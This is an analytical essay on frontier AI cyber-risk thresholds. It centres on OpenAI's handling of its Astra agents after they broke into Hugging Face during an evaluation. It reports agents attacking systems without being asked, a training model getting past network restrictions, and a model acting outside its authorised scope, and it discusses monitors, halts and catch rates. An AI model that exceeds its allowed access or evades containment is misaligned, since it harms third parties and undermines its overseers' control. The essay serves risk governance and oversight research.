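The Hugging Face incident shows why measures against malicious users are not enough. Refusals would have been inappropriate because OpenAI wanted the agents to write exploits, and vetting the customer would not have helped because the customer was OpenAI. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for Sol. This is a large improvement against criminals, but it does little to prevent harm by an agent whose user asked for something harmless.

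The safeguards against misuse and misalignment overlap in places. OpenAI points out that refusals and usage monitoring can also limit what a misaligned model does with its own abilities or another model's. For example, a model may refuse to write malware for another model, just as it would for a person. Alignment does less to prevent misuse if it only makes the model better at following instructions, because those instructions may come from a criminal.

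OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how its models should behave. According to CNA, the October version requires models to understand what users, developers and OpenAI intend and value, instead of following instructions literally. An agent that met this standard would realise that someone who asks for a high benchmark score doesn't want it to attack another company. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the new version.

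### When the model can act by itself

The simplest argument on OpenAI's list for why a misaligned model would not cause harm is that it lacks autonomous capability. A model that can't carry out a long task alone can't carry out a harmful one alone, even if it is inclined to. OpenAI would support this argument with tests of Long-range Autonomy. It lists no safeguards for the argument because a lack of capability is a finding about the model rather than a protection.

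Once a model crosses an autonomy threshold, OpenAI can no longer argue that it is safe because it lacks the ability to cause harm. OpenAI then has to rely on alignment, oversight and restricted access, which are all harder to establish. If a model keeps failing at long tasks despite large budgets and good tools, that is fairly direct evidence that it can't do them. Good behaviour in tests is less conclusive, because the model may behave differently in a situation that nobody tested. Developers also have to maintain access restrictions and monitors, which isn't necessary when a model is simply incapable, and one badly configured system can defeat them.

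OpenAI's framework doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High standard "super vague". It says the directions for misuse safeguards are fine and some of those for misalignment are "quite worrying", but that the necessary level of assurance is very unclear for both. The framework suggests ways to check safeguards. For oversight, testers could train an agent to misbehave and measure how often the monitors catch it. But the framework sets no required catch rate, and a monitor that caught 95% of attempts could be adequate for an agent that rarely makes any but not for one that makes thousands a day.

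OpenAI's published examples also concern only the High level. When Astra became Critical, the framework had no worked-out standard for that level.

### Why the duty begins before release

Until a developer releases a model, outside criminals can't use it unless they steal it or have help from an insider. Delaying the release therefore protects well against misuse, but not against a model that misbehaves during training or testing, because the model already has whatever access the developer has given it.

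Safety testing can itself give a model the opportunity to do harm. To find out what the model can do, testers give it good tools, a large budget and few restrictions, often before they know much about its propensity for harm. This is the right way to measure capability, but it makes containment during the test much more important.

OpenAI's cyber thresholds partly address harm that no person asked for. At High, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse for external deployment and safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in an evaluation, which is arguably not a deployment. A company could meet all the High requirements and still leave a similar test unmonitored. At Critical, the requirement covers all of development.

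OpenAI did not monitor the model in the July test. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the activities it considered riskiest: internal use of its best models and reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI's retrospective tests indicate that the safeguards already on its customers' models would have prevented the break-in.

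OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimated in August that this added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. It aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging something. If the alert concerned a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they established within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

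An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 360 actions in an hour, and 700 such agents take about 250,000. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that by November, OpenAI had built a system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. But someone or something still has to give the order, and that decision could account for most of the delay in stopping the model.

The mix of protections changes as a model moves towards release. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI trains the model without live internet access because it knows least about the model's alignment at that stage and can't depend on it. Employees who later use the model for practical work give it wider access, including to code and internal messages, and OpenAI then relies more on alignment and monitoring. In terms of the product, OpenAI first reduces O, then relies increasingly on a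 low T. OpenAI also admits that sandboxing alone can't contain a highly capable model, so it can't treat O as zero even during training.

Once a model is public, these safeguards affect people who have done nothing wrong. The monitors on Astra check for unauthorised actions by the model, whoever the user is, and can stop a long task that has nothing to do with security. Some users can review the action and continue, but tasks run through software connected directly to OpenAI's service just stop.

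### Halting at Critical, on paper and in practice

OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Between July and November 2026, OpenAI stopped and restarted its work several times.

| Date | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| July | Paused model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or reach the internet, then reviewed them one by one |
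| 7 August | Announced that Astra might be Critical and paused internal work that fell short of stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Named Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| September | Stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days |
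| 18 November | Described safety reviews between stages of development and confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra |

If "halt" means stopping all work on the model, OpenAI did not halt, because some training and evaluation of Astra continued throughout August under the stricter controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the 7 August decision as a slowdown until the right safeguards were in place, and treats this as what the framework requires, although the framework uses the stronger word "halt".

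OpenAI has a reasonable defence, however. The halt applies to a model that has reached Critical, and in August OpenAI had found only that it couldn't rule out that Astra had. By the time it decided that Astra was Critical, it had also decided that the safeguards were good enough. On this reading, the halt never applied. Some of the continued work was also useful for safety, since OpenAI prioritised safety and alignment research when it moved work into more secure systems.

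The weakness is that the same company decides when a model is Critical and when the safeguards suffice, and it can announce both on the same day. Astra took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to Critical, and the large training run restarted during that time. Under OpenAI's rules, its leaders make the final decision and can do so without the Safety Advisory Group, although the board can reverse it. The halt also ends once OpenAI has *specified* adequate safeguards, and having them in place is a separate requirement.

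Both of OpenAI's broad pauses in training followed something a model had done. The two-week pause came after the break-in at Hugging Face. IT之家 reports that the 11-day pause came after a model in training got past network restrictions in September and gained limited internet access. Capability thresholds alone would not have required either pause, because neither incident depended on a new finding about what the model could do.

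Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI already had an earlier Astra on the market at the Critical level, so it held this one back because of its tendency to act outside that scope, not because of its capabilities.

OpenAI says it made the pauses because its safeguards have to stay ahead of its models and it needed time to strengthen them. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of the September pause as an argument for common standards across the industry. A company that pauses alone can't tell whether its rivals are being equally careful. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that Anthropic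 delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, a decision Anthropic says it made independently of any security incidents.

### Letting outsiders check

Outsiders can check a halt to some extent by seeing whether a model appears, but they can't easily check T, because the evidence is in training records, internal transcripts and staff conversations. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

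The programme concentrates on misalignment. ITPro reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will examine whether training encouraged models to undermine their developers, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Answering these questions would be more useful for assessing undirected harm than another test of hacking skill.

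Critics object mainly to the assessors' limited access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

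The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and its choice of partners but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. Some of the terms he quotes are fairly strong. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

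The critics are right that this is less than an employee can see. Informal conversation may be how an outsider would learn of an incident that no report mentions, and missing even one incident can greatly change an estimate of how often something rare happens.

### The promised rewrite

OpenAI promised on 18 August to revise its framework, but had apparently not published a new version by the end of November. Its other publications from that period cover parts of the subject. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI wrote there that it was still working on a framework to codify these practices. Its November account of its safeguards describes a review before each new stage of development, which moves the duty earlier, but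 the account describes current practice and sets no new thresholds.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a similar name but is not the rewrite. It dates from May, before the promise, and deals with legal requirements such as the EU's AI Act. OpenAI says there that it will keep using the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks.

The delay matters in practice because OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but has since placed at least two models, Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra, at that level. There is also some doubt about who is responsible for the work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

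OpenAI's 30 November proposal for industry-wide limits suggests how capability thresholds might be rewritten. A News reports that the criteria for passing the first limit would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. A developer would then have to show that this safeguard works before building a more capable model, whether or not anyone could name a likely attacker.

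However, the limit itself would rest largely on perplexity. According to InfoCom, Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also does not measure propensity, so two models could predict text equally well and still differ as much as Sol and Astra did when OpenAI tested them with decoys.

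## Ways to rewrite human-uplift thresholds for AI agents

Developers may not need to rewrite their uplift thresholds for agents, because uplift depends only on success rates, whether the model gave advice or did all the work. In the ten-step example, a novice finishes the attack 0.1% of the time by hand and 35% of the time by launching an agent that does everything. That is an uplift of about 357 times, while Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk in biology was 5 times.

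Keeping the old wording also has practical advantages. Nobody has to decide what "without human intervention" means, because a bank theft with three human approvals counts the same as one with none. Uplift also rises early, as the novice is already 110 times as likely to finish when the agent does eight of the ten steps. The Frontier Model Forum says that almost all current cyber thresholds focus on help for attackers, so a developer that keeps to uplift can compare its judgements with its competitors'. New wording would add very little when a novice orders an attack and an agent carries it out.

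### What uplift to novices misses

Human-uplift thresholds don't fit harm that nobody asked the agent to cause. If an employee asks for a market report and the agent breaks into a computer system while preparing it, the employee wasn't attempting a break-in, so there is no human success rate for the agent to improve. A model skilled enough to do this would probably have already crossed the threshold for uplift to novices. But crossing that threshold would prompt safeguards against misuse, which would do little to stop the employee's agent from breaking in.

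Uplift per attempt also leaves out the number of attempts. A moderately skilled attacker working by hand might succeed 30% of the time, with each attempt taking ten working days. An agent might raise the success rate to only 35%, an uplift of 1.2 times, but cut each attempt to an hour. The attacker's successes in 100 working days would then rise from 3 to about 280. The Forum lists as unsettled the related question of how to weigh a little help for a whole population of novices against help that lets one actor mount a very large attack.

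For experts, uplift per attempt can be negative. In the example, the expert's success rate drops from 60% to 35% with the agent, but total successes rise from 6 to 279. Jackson and colleagues cite a phishing experiment with a similar result. Fully automated, personalised emails got 54% of recipients to click, about the same as emails by human experts and far more than the 12% for ordinary phishing. The experts would gain nothing per email, but they would no longer have to research each victim. The Forum notes that company frameworks generally don't deal with highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, even though these attackers may be able to do the most harm.

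Measuring uplift per hour of human work would solve part of the problem:

uplift per hour = (p₁ / t₁) / (p₀ / t₀)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time per attempt, with the model (1) and without it (0). For the expert, the ratio is (0.35 / 1) / (0.60 / 80), or about 47. OpenAI's 2023 framework contained a version of this idea, and its example was a model that more than doubled operators' productivity on key cyber tasks. OpenAI later removed it, and Jackson and colleagues don't know why.

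Measuring uplift per hour still requires a person and a baseline. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, predicts that reliable baseline data on attacks made without AI will become scarce as attackers adopt AI unnoticed. Trials with recruited participants may then be the only way to estimate uplift.

### Adding an autonomy clause

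The smallest repair is to keep the uplift threshold and add another way of crossing it. A developer could write:

> The model significantly increases a person's chance of carrying out a severe cyberattack, or it completes such an attack by itself in at least 10% of attempts against a network with active defenders. Approvals that a script could give do not count as human help. The threshold applies whether or not anyone asked for the attack.

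The industry is already close to this. The Forum describes a consensus on two core cyber thresholds, one for models that help non-experts and one for models that carry out attacks autonomously. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy covered both with one phrase, referring to models that could "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated attacks.

Testing the new clause is fairly cheap because it needs no participants. If a model's true success rate were 10%, the chance of 29 failures in a row would be

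0.9²⁹ ≈ 4.7%

so 29 failed runs would be reasonable evidence that the rate is lower, provided that the testers made a serious effort. At the $85 or so that a very long run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost the UK's AI Security Institute, that comes to about $2,500.

The clause covers an AI system's ability to cause harm, whether or not a person directs it to, but does not measure its propensity to do so undirected. Crossing the threshold should therefore lead to tests for unrequested behaviour, safeguards against misalignment, and stronger protection against misuse.

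The clause is also pass-or-fail, so an agent that does nine of ten steps well but can't do the tenth fails it. CSIS suggests that evaluators record which human interventions an agent still needs, which would show how close it is to passing. A developer could publish that list with the verdict, along with the tools, passwords and retries it allowed the agent.

### Replacing a named expert

Anthropic's newer threshold for novel biological weapons depends on whether the model can substitute for a scarce specialist. A cyber version might be:

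> A team that uses the model but has no experienced exploit developer carries out at least as many successful attacks in a month as a similar team that has one but uses no AI.

Researchers would compare these two kinds of team with a third that has neither the model nor the specialist.

This wording works for both chatbots and agents, and a model could meet the threshold long before it could run a whole attack. Developers could also name several kinds of specialist. The Forum already recommends separate checks on whether a model can find zero-days, write complex malware or move from one part of a system to another, and each of these tasks has its own experts.

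The words "in a month" can affect whether an agent counts as a substitute for an expert. In the ten-step example, the agent succeeds on 35% of attempts and the expert on 60%, so the agent does not replace the expert when they are compared per attempt. Over 100 days, however, a novice with the agent succeeds 279 times and the unaided expert six times. A developer that applied Anthropic's idea to cybersecurity without specifying a time period could conclude that this agent is no substitute for an expert.

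Some of what agents do has no human counterpart. The hacker who sent agents against more than 1,200 websites in 2026 lacked years of working time more than any particular specialist. The comparison with a named expert can also become outdated. Once every exploit developer works with AI, researchers will struggle to find a team that works without it, and will have to estimate how such people performed in the past. The wording also excludes undirected harm, because the employee who wanted a market report had no hacking team for the agent to join.

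### The least skilled operator who succeeds

A developer could instead set the threshold by how little the operator needs to know:

> At least 10% of people with no security training, given one week and $1,000 of computing, complete the attack with the model.

The coding company Magic has published something like this. One of its conditions, as Jackson and colleagues quote it, is that a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. CSIS wants US agencies to develop tests that compare novices, experts, organisations and states.

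Testers could work down from experts to students to people with no training and report the lowest skill level at which 10% succeed. For the lowest level, they could replace the person with a script that answers "yes" to every request. If the script does as well as trained people, the operator's skill no longer matters. This puts human attackers and autonomous agents on one scale without a separate definition of autonomy. The scale also has no ceiling problem, because it doesn't depend on a control group.

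Small trials would often give the wrong answer for models near the threshold. In the eight-step version of the example, 11% of novices succeed, which is just enough to meet the threshold. But in a trial with 20 novices, there is about a 35% chance that fewer than two succeed and the model appears to miss it. Recruits also differ in ways that "no security training" doesn't capture. The Anthropic engineers who asked Claude Mythos Preview for an exploit had no security training, but they weren't typical beginners.

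The bigger weakness is that once a script can operate an agent, a better agent can't score any lower on the scale, even if it succeeds ten times as often or costs a hundredth as much. The scale also doesn't measure how much more an expert can now do, or what the agent does unasked.

### Human hours and money per success

The most developed cost-based proposal is *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025). They argue that the main cyber danger from AI is a sudden fall in the cost of attack stages that used to be slow, expensive or too difficult for most attackers. Cost here means time, labour, specialised knowledge and the difficulty of repeating an attack on many targets.

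Their method resembles how economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a representative basket of goods. The researchers began with more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's threat analysts, and chose seven typical kinds of attack. For each kind, they looked for the stages where attackers face the greatest obstacles. Evaluators then test how much time or effort a model saves at those stages and combine the savings into a "cost differential score".

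Rodriguez and colleagues did not set a cut-off for this score. Their published results, for a Gemini model from early 2025, are mainly success rates instead of hours or dollars. A threshold could use hours and dollars directly:

> With the model, a person can successfully attack a typical mid-sized company using at most 50 hours of human work and $5,000 in total, counting failed attempts and a share of the cost of the attack software.

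Leaving out the software for the moment, the average cost of a success is

C = (w × h + k) / p

where w is the value of an hour of the person's time, h the hours per attempt, k the cost of running the model and p the chance of success. Suppose that the expert's time is worth $100 an hour and that each attempt with the agent costs $50 to run. A success costs the expert about $13,400 by hand, $4,200 when the agent does eight steps and $430 when it does all ten. The falling success rate no longer hides the danger.

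The limit on cost excludes agents that few criminals would pay for, such as one that needs no human time but costs $1 million per success. That agent would meet a limit on hours alone. The limit on hours indicates how many attacks one person could run. Counting a share of the time spent building the software also matters, because this can take a lot of skilled work. If building it takes 1,000 hours, that adds 100 hours to each success for a group that succeeds ten times, and one hour for a group that succeeds 1,000 times.

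Some developers already define thresholds partly by cost. One of Magic's conditions is that the model makes it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to find new zero-days or break critical infrastructure. Meta's scenarios require automation for "significantly less" than services cost on the black market. Meta can look up those prices, but if criminals adopt AI and lower them, the next model has to be cheaper still to meet the threshold. Setting the threshold at a fixed sum avoids this problem.

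Combining the savings from each stage into one score can also mislead. For example, an attack might have four stages that take 10 hours each and a fifth that takes 60. A model that eliminates the four short stages saves 40 hours, and a model that eliminates the long one saves 60. But the average saving per stage is 80% for the first model and only 20% for the second. Evaluators can avoid this problem by adding up the hours saved. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest weighting attacks or stages by how common or critical they are, but that wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

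Bottlenecks also change over time. In the 2025 tests, Gemini solved 40% of the challenges on operational security, which includes evading detection, but only about 6% of those on exploiting flaws. GPT-6 Astra showed the opposite pattern in Irregular's tests a year and a half later. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but a developer that kept looking for risk in the same skills as in 2025 could easily miss it.

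A price cut, such as OpenAI offering GPT-6.1 Terra at a tenth of Astra's price, can push a model past a threshold based on money. That is reasonable, since cheaper attacks are more dangerous. Stolen computing power is harder to handle, because for some attackers k is close to zero whatever the developer charges. When harm is undirected, nobody is paying for an attack, so the cost per success has no clear meaning.

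### Estimating expected harm

The most ambitious repair replaces the model's ability with the damage it is likely to cause:

> Developing or releasing the model would add more than $1 billion a year to expected harm, including harm that no person asked for.

Jackson and colleagues propose Bayesian networks for this kind of estimate. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts, called nodes, joined by arrows that show which facts affect which. Each node has a table of probabilities that depend on the nodes pointing to it. When researchers learn something, such as a test result, they enter it at one node and recalculate the rest.

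Jackson and colleagues sketch a network for phishing, in which the quality of AI writing and the strength of email filters affect whether an employee opens a malicious email. They don't work through any numbers, so apart from the click rates of 54% and 12% above, the following figures are invented. Half of phishing emails are AI-written. Filters let through 30% of those and 10% of the others. The chance that a phishing email gets through and the recipient clicks is

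P(click) = 0.5 × 0.30 × 0.54 + 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.12 ≈ 8.7%

Without AI, P(click) would be 0.10 × 0.12, or 1.2%. The network can also be used to work backwards from a click to the probability that the email was AI-written, which is 0.081 / 0.087, or about 93%. If a better filter lets through only 5% of AI-written emails, P(click) falls to about 2%, so a threshold set at 5% would no longer be crossed even though the model had not changed.

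To include agents, researchers can add a node for autonomy that affects the number of attacks, a link Jackson and colleagues mention. If agents let attackers send 100 times as many emails, and better emails raise the click rate from 1.2% to 8.7%, then 1,000 emails with 12 clicks become 100,000 emails with 8,700 clicks. The better emails multiply clicks by about 7, and the higher volume multiplies them by 100.

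The organisation SaferAI has gone further and filled in actual estimates. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. In each one,

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

The researchers used historical data and expert review to estimate each factor's value without AI. For one scenario, nine cybersecurity experts then estimated how the factors would change as AI got better at two sets of hacking tests, discussed their answers and estimated again. For the other scenarios, the researchers used language models to simulate the experts.

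The AI of 2025 increased the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios. AI also did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, which is a good reason not to rely on novices alone.

All nine scenarios start from a human attacker. SaferAI intends its general method, described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), to cover loss of control too, but began with cyber because AI was already increasing the risk there and because cyber risk is easier to quantify. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues find a similar gap in older cyber risk analysis tools, which were designed for human attackers and don't account for an AI system that is itself the attacker.

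In principle, undirected harm is easy to add. The hypothetical model described earlier, which caused 50 unrequested break-ins a month, would add $60 million a year to the total at $100,000 per break-in. No other repair puts harm by criminals and harm by a misbehaving model on the same scale, but real numbers for it are hard to find.

### The five repairs in the ten-step example

The table applies each repair to the three stages of the example. The cut-offs are assumptions. The expected-harm calculation also assumes 1,000 novices and ten experts who each spend 100 working days a year on attacks, with damage of $100,000 per success.

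| Threshold | Assumed cut-off | Agent does no steps | Agent does eight | Agent does all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing uplift, novices | 5 times per attempt | Not crossed | Crossed (110 times) | Crossed (357 times) |
| Existing uplift, experts | 5 times per attempt | Not crossed | Not crossed (0.65 times) | Not crossed (0.58 times) |
| Autonomy clause by itself | Agent finishes alone in 10% of attempts | Not crossed | Not crossed | Crossed (35%) |
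| Replacing an expert, per attempt | Novice with agent matches unaided expert's 60% | Not crossed | Not crossed (11%) | Not crossed (35%) |
| Replacing an expert, per 100 days | Novice with agent matches unaided expert's 6 successes | Not crossed | Not crossed (5) | Crossed (279) |
| Least skilled operator | 10% of novices succeed | Not crossed | Crossed (11%) | Crossed (35%) |
| Cost per success | 50 hours and $5,000, for anyone | Not crossed (134 hours) | Crossed (41 hours, $4,200) | Crossed (3 hours, $430) |
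| Expected harm | $1 billion a year added | Not crossed | Not crossed ($550 million) | Crossed ($28 billion) |

When the agent does everything, nearly all the thresholds agree. The choice of threshold matters most when the agent does eight steps and people still do a fifth of the work. In that case, cost per success is the only rewritten threshold that reflects the expert's growing output, because the expert is the one who meets its limits.

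Several of these results are sensitive to the numbers chosen. The cost threshold would not be crossed at eight steps if the limit were 40 hours instead of 50 or, for the least skilled operator, if 15% of novices had to succeed instead of 10%. With 2,000 novices instead of 1,000, expected harm would reach about $1.1 billion at eight steps and cross its threshold. The $28 billion estimate for the last stage is probably too high, because it assumes that more than 280,000 attacks a year succeed and that attackers never run short of targets.

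In all three stages, a person wants the attack. For a model that acts without being asked, only the autonomy clause and expected harm are much use. Developers could sensibly combine a limit on the cost per success, to trigger safeguards against misuse, with an autonomy clause, to trigger safeguards against misalignment. They could test both now. The substitution test seems better suited to biology, where a team still needs a laboratory and trained staff and may lack only one kind of knowledge.

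### Objections

Irregular's argument that partial automation already does damage applies to the autonomy clause. At eight steps, the clause's threshold has not been crossed, even though the expert's successes have tripled and the novice's have gone from practically none to five. This is a decisive objection to using autonomy as the only threshold, but a much weaker one if crossing either threshold is enough, because the cost limit then takes effect earlier. Developers would have to avoid saving all their serious safeguards for the later threshold.

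A model might also meet an autonomy threshold without being able to do much harm. It could take over an undefended practice network, or succeed so rarely that each success costs more than it is worth. Needless restrictions would hinder defenders, who use the same abilities to find and repair flaws, and CSIS warns against restricting capable cyber models too heavily. Developers can reduce false alarms by specifying the defences, success rate and cost in the threshold, as the sample wordings do.

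But each added condition can exclude something dangerous. Jackson and colleagues criticise company thresholds for concentrating on novel attacks and on targets with the best available protection, such as the fully patched corporate network in one of Meta's scenarios. Ordinary attacks on ordinary companies may become much more damaging before any AI system meets those thresholds. The test network should therefore have defences typical of its real counterparts.

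The objection that expected-harm figures rest on guesses is largely correct. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), experts estimated that the models of the time raised an attacker's chance of creating working malware from 25% to between 30 and 35%, but they disagreed widely. Murray and colleagues found that estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage varied much more than estimates of the chance of success. This makes harm from agents especially hard to estimate, because their main effect may be on the number of attempts. The experts that Murray and colleagues simulated with language models gave lower totals than the human experts and were more certain about them, so replacing people with models could make the figures look better founded than they are.

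The structure of the calculation is uncertain too. Ten uncertain factors form 45 pairs that might be related, but according to the workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues, most current models treat the factors as independent.

Even a perfect estimate would not settle how much harm is too much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

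The best reply is that the other thresholds contain the same guesses, less visibly. A developer that chooses "significant" uplift or a factor of five has implicitly assumed how many attackers there are and how much damage they do. Writing the numbers down lets critics find the one they disagree with, which is one of Murray and colleagues' reasons for publishing theirs, though Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact figures for decisions. For now, expected harm is more useful for checking where to put the other thresholds than as a threshold that halts a model by itself. In the example, the estimate at eight steps depends almost entirely on the number of novices, so that is the figure to investigate first.

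The last objection is that a threshold without a human actor hides who is responsible. If a framework describes the AI system as the attacker, a criminal can say that the agent chose the victim, and a developer can say that nobody could have known what the agent would do. This is a real danger in how people talk about such incidents, but a capability threshold sets out what a developer has to do before an attack, not who is to blame afterward. The same developer has those duties whether the attack is eventually caused by a person or by a badly supervised training run.

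A threshold that requires a human attacker can also hide who is responsible. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, there was no criminal to identify, and the people who could have prevented the break-in were those who built, tested and monitored the agents. A threshold that applied only to threat actors would not have covered them. Developers can keep track of human responsibility by recording, for every test and incident, who set the goal, who gave the agent its access and who could have stopped it.
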